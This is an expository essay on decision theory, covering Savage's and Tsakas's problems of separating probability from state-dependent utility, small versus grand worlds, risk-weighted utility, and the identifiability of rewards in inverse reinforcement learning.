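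Drèze's approach, which dates from 1961, lets the agent influence which state occurs. Suppose a chess player can lose a game on purpose, with no downside apart from the loss itself. She likes winning, so without payment she plays to win. She becomes indifferent between winning and losing if we pay her $300 for losing and nothing for winning, and also if we pay her $500 for losing and $100 for winning. An extra $100 after a win must therefore be worth as much to her as an extra $200 after a loss, which makes a dollar worth twice as much to her if she wins.

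Suppose she is indifferent between a dollar bet on winning and a dollar bet on losing, and the stakes are too small to stop her from playing to win. Since a dollar is worth twice as much to her after a win, her probability of winning must be 1/3, but Savage's method would put it at 1/2.

This method requires data that Savage excluded, because the agent now partly controls whether she wins or loses. Tsakas notes that the method can't tell us her beliefs about anything that has already happened, since she can't influence that. Exerting influence also usually has some downside for her. If playing to win is tiring, the payment at which she stops trying reflects both her dislike of effort and her liking for victory, and we can't easily separate them. Drèze and Karni both knew that the method may fail when actions have such downsides. Baccelli adds that this can happen even if the agent satisfies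 all of Savage's postulates. She may believe that she influences the states, but if the effect of her effort and her dislike of it cancel out, as in the manager's case, she bets exactly like someone with no influence.

In papers from 2011 onwards, Karni combined influence with information by having the agent choose both an action and a bet for each signal it might receive. In 2019, Jay Lu proposed using information alone, by observing how an agent's choices vary when the analyst provides different information. Tsakas considers Lu's approach promising, but it relies on choices that vary randomly, so it may need a lot of data.

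### Asking about something else

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a second event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband can join a clinical trial in which he has an equal chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he did, she doesn't care which one he received.

We first offer her bets on whether he received the drug, which pay only if he recovers. Since every prize is paid in the same state of health, the value of a dollar in that state affects all the bets equally, and her choices show how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers. Suppose this probability is 80%, and similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed give 40%.

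Let r be the probability that he recovers, given that he is in the trial. The overall chance of receiving the drug is 50%, so

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. We can now fill in the probabilities of all four combinations.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The placebo doesn't affect his health, so her probability that he recovers without the trial is the same as her probability that he recovers given the placebo, 0.05/0.50 = 10%. Given this belief, her indifference about the insurance implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would have put her probability at 90%.

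If a dollar's value depends only on the husband's health, the reweighting multiplies both combinations in a column by the same factor, so it can't change the 80% and the 40%. It can change r, but only one value of r gives the known 50% chance of the drug. The two percentages also have to differ, because otherwise we could learn nothing about recovery from the drug. With more than two states of health, the proxy needs at least as many possible results as there are states.

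The method replaces one untestable assumption with several that may be easier to accept. The drug must have no side effects that the wife cares about, and she must believe both that the placebo does nothing and that the chance of getting the drug is 50%. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes refute such assumptions but can't verify them. He compares his proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which researchers choose because its assumptions are plausible in that case. If one proxy seems doubtful, another may work, and he also suggests a gene that half of all men carry and a favourable diagnosis from a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan.

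But small errors in these assumptions can matter a lot. If the wife thinks the chance of the drug is 45%, the same answers imply that her probability of recovery without the trial is about 4.5%. If she thinks it is 55%, they imply about 17%.

### Is state-independence a harmless convention?

People who treat utility as only a summary of preferences, as Savage did, can accept all this and still use his probability. In their view, no pair of probability and utility function is the correct one, so they may as well use the simplest. According to Tsakas, early decision theorists mainly wanted to predict choices between acts and to give subjective probability a sound definition, and the state-independent representation was enough for both.

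The convention is harmless for predicting choices among the acts in the ranking, and it remains harmless when the agent learns from ordinary evidence. Suppose the wife sees a test result that is nine times as likely if her husband will stay paralysed as if he will recover. Whether we started her at 90% or 10%, the evidence multiplies the odds of paralysis by nine. In both representations, her expected gain in utility from buying the insurance is now nine times her expected loss, so both predict that she will buy it.

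But suppose a doctor she trusts completely tells her that the chance of recovery is 50%, and that this replaces her earlier estimate. If she started at 90% and values a dollar equally in both states, she should now buy the insurance, since it gives her equal chances of losing $10,000 and gaining $90,000. If she started at 10% and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, she should refuse it, because the possible loss now matters nine times as much as the possible gain. The two representations predicted the same choices before, but they predict different ones here because the doctor's statement sets her probability to 50% in both and leaves her utilities unchanged.

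The convention also matters when we use her probability for something other than predicting her choices. If her husband's doctors asked her opinion because she sees him every day, it would matter greatly whether she thought he was 90% or 10% likely to recover.

It goes most obviously wrong when she can affect the outcome. If utility depends only on money, and she has the same amount of money either way, his recovery makes no difference to her, so we would have to predict that she would pay nothing for a cure. Her ranking of bets doesn't support that prediction, because we could add a million to the utility of every outcome in which he recovers without changing any of her choices between bets. Each bet's expected utility would rise by the same amount.

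## When does a simplified decision problem give the right answer for the full one?

Nearly every written decision problem leaves out something people care about. The cook's table covers only breakfast, although a good breakfast may matter more on some days than on others. Savage found that such a simplified problem can satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities.

### One decision, how to live

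On a strict reading of Savage's theory, a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live. In principle, he could make it once and for all by choosing a plan that covers every contingency. Savage calls this problem the grand world. Its states describe everything that bears on the person's life, and its outcomes specify everything he cares about.

Savage connects it with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its logical extreme, following the proverb would mean surveying every possible policy for the rest of our lives and choosing one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could come close to doing it. We can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. For most decisions, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" is better advice. As a compromise, he confines attention to a problem small enough that we can apply "Look before you leap"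 within it, and he calls such a problem a small world.

A small world ignores some distinctions between the states of a larger world, but it doesn't leave out any states. Suppose someone has a dozen eggs, one of them brown. If he is interested only in the brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state. In the world of all twelve eggs, the same words describe a set of 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten eggs among the other eleven. Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, but he decided against always using the entire history of the universe because he found the idea too vague and because small worlds often make the mathematics simpler.

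Simplifying a decision problem also removes detail from its outcomes. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Getting the convertible is itself a gamble, though Jones seems to be choosing between three certain outcomes. The convertible is fragile, and he will be glad he bought it only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. If someone in his family falls ill, he may need the thousand dollars more than any car. If prices rise sharply, he will be glad to have put the money into something durable. Savage suspected that everything we call an outcome is a gamble in this way, and that a completely certain outcome is an idealisation we may never get close to.

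### Cutting out a small world

In Savage's formal definition, the grand world has a set of states and a probability P. The utility of each grand-world outcome is already known, so a grand-world act assigns a number to every state. We construct a small world from the grand world in three steps.

- We divide the grand-world states into sets that don't overlap and together include every state. Each set, or cell, is one small-world state.
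- We choose some grand-world acts to serve as small-world outcomes. "Getting the convertible" is one of these, with a high number in some grand-world states and a low number in others.
- A small-world act assigns one of these outcomes to each cell. A lottery ticket does this, for example, if it gives Jones the convertible in some cells and nothing in the rest.

A small-world act is therefore also a grand-world act. If it assigns outcome f to cell B, then in any grand-world state in B it gives whatever f gives there. Its expected utility is

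Σ P(B) · E(f | B), summed over all cells B,

where f is the outcome the act assigns to B, and E(f | B) is the expected utility of f given that the true state is in B.

Savage admits that a prize may be more like an opportunity to choose an act than like an act itself. A thousand dollars, for instance, lets Jones buy many things he couldn't otherwise afford. Savage first tries representing the prize by the best act it makes possible.

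We assume that Jones ranks small-world acts exactly as he ranks the corresponding grand-world acts. His preferences are then correct by definition, however crude the small world is. But the probability and the utility function that Savage's method derives from them may be incorrect.

### From one half to three quarters

Suppose Jones thinks that next summer is equally likely to be sunny or wet. Averaged over everything else that might happen, a convertible is worth 3 more to him than having no car if the summer is sunny, and 1 more if it is wet. An observer offers him tickets that pay either a convertible or nothing, depending on the weather and on some coin tosses that don't affect the rest of his life.

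| Jones wins the convertible | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| if the summer is sunny | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| if the summer is wet | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| for certain | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| if the coins produce one of some listed sequences, with total probability r | r × 2 |

The observer adjusts the list of sequences until Jones is indifferent between betting on the coins and betting on a sunny summer. That happens when 2r = 1.5, so the observer records a probability of 3/4 for a sunny summer. The same method gives a probability of 1/4 for a wet summer.

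The general formula follows in the same way. Let g and h be two small-world outcomes, with h better than g, and let B be any cell or set of cells. A bet that pays h in B and g elsewhere is better than g for certain by P(B) · E(h − g | B). A coin bet that pays h with probability r and g otherwise is better than g for certain by r · E(h − g). The observer's probability Q(B) is the value of r that makes these equal, so

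Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

Q equals P if the average advantage of h over g is the same in every cell. If the advantage is larger than usual in B, the observer overestimates B's probability.

Only the difference between the two outcomes matters. If the convertible improved Jones's life by 2 in either kind of summer, the observer would record 1/2, however miserable Jones was in the rain.

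The arithmetic is the same as for trading probability against state-dependent utility, but now there is a correct answer. In the grand world, the utility of Jones's outcomes doesn't depend on the state, so Savage's theorem gives the sunny summer a probability of 1/2. Applied to the small world, the theorem gives 3/4. Someone who regards Savage's probabilities as only a summary of preferences still has to explain why the summary changes when we describe the same preferences more coarsely.

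### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his seven postulates and its probability and utility both match those of the grand world. A pseudo-microcosm satisfies the postulates, but its probability and utility need not match. By this definition every microcosm is also a pseudo-microcosm, so he has to write "a pseudo-microcosm that is not a real microcosm" when he means one whose probability or utility doesn't match.

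If the grand world satisfies the postulates, the small world also satisfies P1 and P2. It satisfies P7 too, because Savage allows it only finitely many outcomes. It satisfies P5 as long as Jones prefers some outcome to another. P3 requires that he rank the outcomes the same way in every cell, unless he is indifferent between all of them there. P4 can fail only if there are three or more outcomes. P6 requires cells as improbable as we like. The weather alone provides only two cells, so Jones's small world satisfies P6 only if it includes the coin tosses. With the coin tosses and only two prizes, it satisfies all seven postulates.

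In Savage's own illustration, which doesn't need coins, each grand-world state is a point in a unit square, and the probability of a region is its area. Small-world states distinguish points only by horizontal position, so each is a vertical line. The outcomes are receiving nothing or one of a few fixed multiples of a prize h, whose value is positive everywhere but may vary from point to point. The recorded probability density at each line is then proportional to the average value of h on that line. If h is worth 3 throughout the left half of the square and 1 throughout the right, the left half gets a probability of 3/4, although its area is 1/2. We can slice the square into vertical strips as thin as we like, so P6 holds too.

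Utility, by contrast, is correct in every pseudo-microcosm, which Savage found somewhat surprising. Suppose Jones's tickets can also award a third prize, the use of a convertible for half the summer, worth 1.5 if it is sunny and 0.5 if it is wet. Its expected utility is 1, half that of the convertible. The observer finds that Jones is indifferent between getting this prize for certain and a 50% chance, decided by the coins, of getting the convertible, and correctly records its utility as half the convertible's. The coins are independent of the weather, so Jones gives sunny and wet summers the same weights when valuing both options.

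How wrong the probabilities are depends on how much the value of the prize varies from one outcome to another. Suppose the cook thinks he has a 10% chance of losing his job, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to him if he lost it. We would infer a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, from his bets for a dollar.

### Why Jones's choices don't give him away

A second Jones thinks a sunny summer is 75% likely and values the convertible at 2 in any weather. His ticket for a sunny summer is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and his ticket for a wet one is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. These are the same values as before, so the two men make the same choice between any two tickets the observer can write. The small world is a microcosm only for the second Jones, but no test that uses only these cells and prizes can distinguish him from the first.

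Dividing the cells more finely doesn't help. Suppose we split sunny summers into those in which Jones gets his holiday and those in which he doesn't. Each has a true probability of 1/4, and the convertible is worth 5 to him with the holiday and 1 without it. The observer now records probabilities of 0.625 for a sunny summer with the holiday and 0.125 for one without. These still add up to 3/4, and the split adds another error, because one of two equally likely events now appears five times as likely as the other.

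A prize whose value doesn't depend on the weather is more useful. Suppose a bicycle is worth 0.5 to the first Jones in either kind of summer. To win a convertible, he would rather bet on a sunny summer (1.5) than on coin sequences with a total probability of 0.6 (1.2). To win a bicycle, he would rather bet on the coins (0.3) than on the sunny summer (0.25). This violates P4, so the observer learns that the enlarged small world is not even a pseudo-microcosm. If we had instead added a sedan worth 1.5 in any weather, Jones would have violated P4 in the same way. He would also have violated P3, because he prefers the convertible to the sedan overall but not in a wet summer.

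But a violation doesn't tell the observer which prize to trust. Bets for bicycles put the probability of a sunny summer at 1/2, while bets for convertibles put it at 3/4. As with the dollar and the yen, his choices don't show which prize holds its value. And if every prize on offer happens to gain value in sunny summers in the same proportion, no violation occurs at all. (Someone reading the task log of an AI system is in a similar position, since "task completed" is as coarse an outcome as "won the convertible".)

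Savage's remedy is to find two outcomes that are each worth the same in every grand-world state. Bets between those two would give the right probabilities. We could get closer to such outcomes by describing them more fully, replacing "the convertible" with "a summer of driving with the roof down". But a fuller description brings back the problem with constant acts, because Jones can't have that summer if it rains for three months. After a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, Savage reluctantly conceded that even the idea of a grand-world outcome takes the grand world "pretty seriously".

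He was more confident about lotteries, where the number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the prize. A car is worth as much to that person if ticket 17 is drawn as if ticket 18 is. In general, the observer's probabilities are correct if the cells are statistically independent of everything that affects the value of the prizes.

Savage thought the chance of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but he admitted that he had no criterion anyone could apply in practice, which he considered "ground for caution". His optimism seems reasonable for drums and coins, but less so for events like illness, unemployment and war, which change what money can do for people. These are also the events for which we most want to know what probability someone assigns.

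### Calculating in a small world

So far we have assumed that Jones already has preferences that take the grand world into account. But people often simplify a problem because they don't yet know what they prefer, and then the choice itself can be wrong.

Suppose Jones looks up the weather records and finds that half of all summers are sunny. He judges that a convertible is worth 2 to him, averaged over summers, and concludes that a ticket for a sunny summer is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. If someone offers him a 60% chance of the convertible on the coins instead, worth 1.2, he takes it. This is a mistake, because the ticket is worth 1.5. Jones combined the grand world's probability (1/2) with the small world's utility (2). He would have got the right answer by taking both numbers from the small world (3/4 × 2) or both from the grand world (1/2 × 3).

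We can avoid the mistake by giving each outcome a separate utility in each cell. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, credit James Joyce (1999, 2000) with a partition-invariant formulation of expected utility theory, which gives the same results however finely we divide the possibilities. The utility of a coarse outcome has to be the average utility of the detailed outcomes it includes, weighted by their probabilities. For Jones, "the convertible in a sunny summer" gets 3 and "the convertible in a wet summer" gets 1. With these numbers, any small world gives the same ranking as the grand world.

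This works well for someone making a decision who already knows his probabilities and utilities, but it doesn't help an observer who is trying to infer them. Once the convertible can have a different utility in each cell, Jones's choices no longer determine a unique probability.

### Risk-weighted theories

Some theories of rational choice aren't partition invariant. One is risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to accommodate people who violate P2 in Allais's example.

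Buchak's theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds a weighted gain in utility for each step up to the next better outcome. Ordinary expected utility weights each gain by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first applies a risk function r to this probability. If r(p) = p², for example, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, which makes the agent averse to risk.

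Thoma and Weisberg show that combining outcomes can change a gamble's risk-weighted value. Suppose a gamble gives utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with probability 1/3 each. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we combine the two worst outcomes into one, we value that outcome as an equal chance of 0 and 1, which has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The coarser gamble then gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. With ordinary expected utility, the combined outcome would be worth 1/2, and the gamble would be worth 1 under either description.

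Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg object that the theory gets its appeal from small-world examples. In the grand world, a million dollars for certain is not a certain outcome, because the winner may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or have very good luck. Thoma and Weisberg model this uncertainty by replacing each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where a million dollars is worth 1, and they use p² as the risk function. In Allais's example, people typically prefer A to B and C to D.

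| Gamble | Value with fixed outcomes | Value with bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.012 | −0.079 |

With the bell curves, B beats A, so the theory no longer gives the preferences it was meant to explain. Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of p from 1 to 10, and none gave the usual pattern at this standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 produces the pattern for powers between about 2.05 and 2.9. But then bad luck that cancels out a million dollars would be a ten-standard-deviation event, and they don't think anyone can be that sure of how life will go. They grant that a differently shaped risk function or a more realistic model might do better.

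A defender of Buchak's theory could let the agent decide how much detail counts. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the theory's advice would then depend on how the agent frames the problem. They add that, by Buchak's own account, her theory and expected utility theory recommend much the same choices in the grand world. If so, someone with no time to consider the grand world would do better to maximise ordinary expected utility in a small one.

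### Who chooses the small world?

Savage believed that choosing a small world takes judgement and experience, and that nobody can write complete rules for it. He was reassured that people have a lot of practice at it and mostly agree. Gyntelberg and Hansen (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"*, give each group of related decisions its own small world with its own probabilities, and use further axioms to fit these together into a single grand world. The axioms require the small worlds to fit together but provide no method for finding ones that do.

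In Shafer's view, people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. An expected-utility analysis is then only an argument by analogy that compares the decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy is sometimes persuasive, but sometimes another argument is better. This view fits Savage's confidence about the drum, since drawing tickets from a drum is a game of chance. But if Jones has never formed any grand-world preferences, there may be no true probability for his small world to match, and 1/2 and 3/4 are then the results of two analyses of his problem, one more careful than the other.

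*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that Savage's theory should be confined to small worlds and criticizes most economists for applying it everywhere. In Binmore's reading, an agent arrives at the probabilities in Savage's theorem by imagining every course that events might take, judging by gut feeling what she would believe after each, and adjusting those judgments until they are consistent. She can do this only if she can foresee everything she might learn, and nobody could have expected Isaac Newton, for example, to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

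Binmore compares people who ignore this limit to those who insist that the earth is flat because the angles of every triangle they have measured add up to 180 degrees. He claims that Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the theory outside a small world, which slightly overstates Savage's remark about planning one's whole life. They also seem to disagree about what counts as a small world. Binmore includes any game almost by definition, while Savage gives chess as an example of something too large for us to plan completely.

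The restriction doesn't solve the problem with the convertible. Even if Jones foresaw every combination of weather, coins and prizes, and adjusted his bets until they were consistent, the observer would still record 3/4.

Binmore's discussion of experiments suggests that the person choosing may also have a different small world in mind from the person watching. In Ellsberg's example, people avoid bets on colours whose proportions they don't know. Binmore and his colleagues found very little of this behaviour when they presented the problem in a small-world setting. The most important factor seemed to be making it hard for subjects to suspect that the experimenter was manipulating the draw. A subject who suspects this is considering a state that the experimenter left out.

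Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, identifies three situations that don't fit into a small-world table. The agent may have no single probability distribution over the states, may not know which outcome an act has in a given state, or may have left out some states. She argues that each requires its own modification of Savage's axioms.

Critics sometimes treat such problems as a reason to give up on probabilities. One alternative, Conviction Narrative Theory, holds that people facing deep uncertainty rely on stories they find convincing. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses its proponents of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world but praise their own for how it handles small-world problems. This objection doesn't make probabilistic theories any better at choosing a small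 world, but it does mean that proponents of a rival theory have to show that theirs can choose one.

### When the description changes

In Savage's analysis, the small world and the grand world stay fixed. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, considers an agent whose descriptions of states and outcomes change over time. In one example, a planner deciding where to build a nuclear power plant on an island may not have thought of tsunamis at all, or may have thought of them without distinguishing them by direction. Savage's small worlds allow only the second kind of simplification.

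Dietrich gives six axioms under which the agent maximises expected utility at every stage and revises her utilities and probabilities only in restricted ways. The utilities of outcomes in both the old and new descriptions may change only in their zero point and unit. The probabilities of events in both descriptions must keep their ratios, and enough probabilities must never change. Suppose the planner thought a storm twice as likely as an earthquake, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If she then thinks of tsunamis and gives them a probability of 0.1, the other two probabilities fall to 0.18 and 0.09, so a storm is still twice as likely as an earthquake.

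Binmore treats new possibilities more cautiously. Suppose the planner gave tsunamis a probability of 0.1 without thinking about direction, and now realises that direction matters. Dietrich's planner gives each direction its own probability, whereas Binmore's planner knows only that the probability of a tsunami from the north is between 0 and 0.1. She evaluates a gamble on it by averaging these two limits.

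Jones seems to break Dietrich's rule about ratios. If we describe the prize only as "the convertible", his bets imply that a sunny summer is three times as likely as a wet one. If we instead give a convertible in the sun and a convertible in the rain separate utilities, his bets imply that the two summers are equally likely. Under the rule, the ratio should have stayed the same, because both descriptions include both kinds of summer. Yet Jones has maximised expected utility in the grand world throughout, and neither his beliefs nor his values have changed.

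## What does a trained policy reveal about its reward?

Savage treats a whole plan as a single act. A trained system usually decides one step at a time, and each step affects what it faces next. Machine-learning researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some situation s and takes an action a. Transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that this leads to situation s′, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

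r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive steps. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call the situations "states", but they are not states in Savage's sense, because the agent's own actions help determine them.

In Savage's terms, a policy is an act, the sequence of situations and actions it leads to is an outcome, and the discounted sum of rewards is that outcome's utility. Savage allows any utility for any outcome, so requiring utility to be a discounted sum is much more restrictive. In a world with two rooms and two actions, for example, four rewards determine the utility of infinitely many sequences.

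Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from an agent's policy. Unlike Savage's theorem, it assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and that the agent believes them too. An observer who doesn't know them at first can estimate them from a long record by counting where each action leads, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. But these counts don't show what the agent thinks its actions do. A robot that never enters a room may dislike the room, or it may wrongly believe that the door is locked. Standard inverse reinforcement learning rules out the second explanation by assumption.

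### A reward that explains every policy

Many rewards can fit the same policy, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognized when they set out the first methods for inferring a reward from a policy in 2000. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything. Under this reward, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's description of all the rewards that fit. Suppose the reward depends only on the situation the agent arrives in, and write R for the list of these rewards. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

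(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities, one for an agent that follows π and one for an agent that takes action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of arriving in each situation and following π from then on. The inequality therefore means the agent can't gain by taking a different action once and then returning to π. If R is zero, both sides are equal.

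Suppose an agent can walk between three rooms, A, B and C, and always goes to B. The inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C). We can't infer from these whether the agent prefers A or C, or how much better it finds B.

### Two rewards for living in B

Rewards that look very different can also lead to the same policy. Suppose an agent lives in a world with only two rooms, A and B, can stay or move at each step, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

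| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 |

The first reward seems to describe an agent that enjoys being in B, while the second seems to describe one that likes arriving in B, gets nothing from being there and hates to leave. Both agents go to B and stay. Under the first reward, staying in B for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so starting from A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the second, staying in B is worth 0 and starting from A is worth 9. Each mistake also lowers the value by the same amount under both rewards: 0.9 for waiting one extra step in A, and 1.9 for leaving B and coming straight back.

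Ng and co-authors explained this in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each situation, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every step from s to s′. This is potential shaping. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, it adds 9 for entering B, −1 for staying there and −10 for leaving, which turns the first reward into the second. Over a whole sequence, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, after discounting. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting situation. The agent can't change where it starts, so its preferences between policies stay the same.

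If the potential is the same everywhere, shaping adds a constant to every reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B because it either likes B or dislikes A. Suppose an agent that likes B gets 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each that begins in A, while an agent that dislikes A gets 0 for each step that begins in B and −1 for each that begins in A. The two rewards differ by 1 in both states, so no choice in an endless task can distinguish them.

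But suppose the agent starts in A and can end the task at once for a reward of 0. If it is rewarded for being in B, it will continue, because going to B gives a return of 9. If it is penalized for being in A, it will stop, because even the quickest way out gives a return of -1. Shaping can no longer turn one reward into the other, because the potential has to be zero once the task is over.

### A door that sticks

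Suppose the door from A to B starts to stick, so the agent sometimes tries to move but stays in A. Whether our two rewards still lead to the same policy depends on what we attach them to.

If we attach rewards to transitions, as in the table, the second reward is 9 only when the agent arrives in B, and 0 when an attempt fails and the agent steps from A to A. The best policy is still the same under both rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the 1999 result that shaping preserves the best policies for any transition probabilities and any starting point, as long as the discount stays the same.

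We could instead attach the reward to the situation and the action, so that the second reward gives 9 for *trying* to move from A to B. This makes no difference while the door always opens. If the door is locked for good, the agent can keep pushing at it and earn 9 each time, for a discounted total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. An agent already in B would even accept −10 to leave, since −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71 is better than the 0 it gets by staying. An agent with the first reward would stay in B. The two agents also behave differently if the door sticks more than about 21% of the time.

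The 9 was the discounted potential of B, 0.9 × 10, assuming the agent would reach B. When rewards depend only on the situation and the action, shaping builds the old transition probabilities into the rewards, so the shaped rewards are wrong for the new probabilities.

The agent's behaviour before the door stuck can't show which version is right, because no attempt to move had ever failed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this second kind of freedom S′-redistribution. It lets us change the rewards of individual transitions as long as the expected reward of each action in each situation stays the same under the current probabilities. Impossible transitions can have any reward.

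### What an agent's mistakes reveal

Even if we ignore S′-redistribution, a strictly optimal policy is compatible with far more rewards than those that differ only by shaping. The policy shows that leaving B is a mistake, but not whether the mistake lowers the expected return by 1.9 or by a million. Skalse and colleagues' result implies that whatever value we choose for each situation and whatever positive loss we choose for each mistake, some reward produces them.

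An agent that sometimes makes mistakes tells us more, provided we know how its mistakes arise. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and then continuing as the agent normally does. A common assumption is that the agent chooses a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), summed over all actions b,

where λ measures the amount of noise. The agent then chooses better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better they are:

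Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log [π(a | s)/π(b | s)].

Suppose λ is 1, and the agent moves to B 80% of the time when it is in A and stays 90% of the time when it is in B. Then moving to B is better than staying in A by log 4 ≈ 1.39, and staying in B is better than leaving by log 9 ≈ 2.20.

There are two popular explanations for this randomness. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the economists' explanation, in which the agent always takes its best action but knows about relevant factors that the observer can't see. In the machine-learning explanation, the agent gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models lead to identical behaviour if the hidden factors follow a particular distribution with the right mean and scale. In that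 case, we couldn't tell which model is true from any record of situations and actions.

With n situations and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides k − 1 independent differences in each situation, which leaves n numbers free. Cao and colleagues prove that these are the values of the n situations. For any policy that takes every action with positive probability, and any values v(s) we like, exactly one reward fits:

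r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all s′.

Changing v is the same as potential shaping, so a noisy policy determines the reward up to shaping. To choose one reward from this set, we need a further assumption. Kang credits the classic result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), who fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation, often by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Here are three rewards that fit the agent above exactly.

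| Assumption | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every situation has a value of zero | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Staying always pays nothing | 0 | 14.92 | 0 | −15.73 |
| Moving always pays nothing | −0.40 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 |

The rewards in the first row are the logarithms of the agent's choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this trivial solution and converts it to satisfy whatever assumption the observer chooses, such as a known average reward in each situation. Taken literally, the first row describes an agent that prefers the actions it usually takes and never needs to plan ahead. These rewards fit the agent's behaviour as well as those in the other two rows, though few people would call them an explanation of it.

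If a policy takes every action at least some of the time, there is a reward that fits it, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent maximises anything. Savage's postulates, by contrast, exclude many patterns of choice. The method also depends on the assumed form of the noise, so it can't be used to find out how the agent makes decisions.

Letting the reward change over time makes it harder to identify, since every step then has its own free values. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the reward that changes the fewest times, and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the identification results to infinite sets of situations and actions. They also study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With n observed sequences, the squared error in the weights, excluding differences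 that don't affect behaviour, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More data from the same environment therefore gives a better estimate of the policy, but doesn't help us choose between the rows of the table.

### Changing the environment

We can learn more by changing the environment. In the example with three rooms, we could lock room B and see whether the agent goes to A or C. If it goes to C, we could then offer it a choice between a door to C and a chute that drops it into B with probability 0.4 and into A otherwise. The agent can't leave whichever room it enters. If it takes the chute, C's reward is less than 40% of the way from A's to B's. Savage measures utilities in the same way, using coin tosses instead of transition probabilities.

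Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, using only a logarithmic number of environments. Each policy includes a choice in every situation, so one environment can reveal many choices at once. The reward is still unique only up to scale, and a reward of zero remains consistent with any behavior. If the experimenter can only choose from a fixed list of environments, they show that picking the most informative one each time is nearly optimal. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes choosing environments one after another for an expert to act in.

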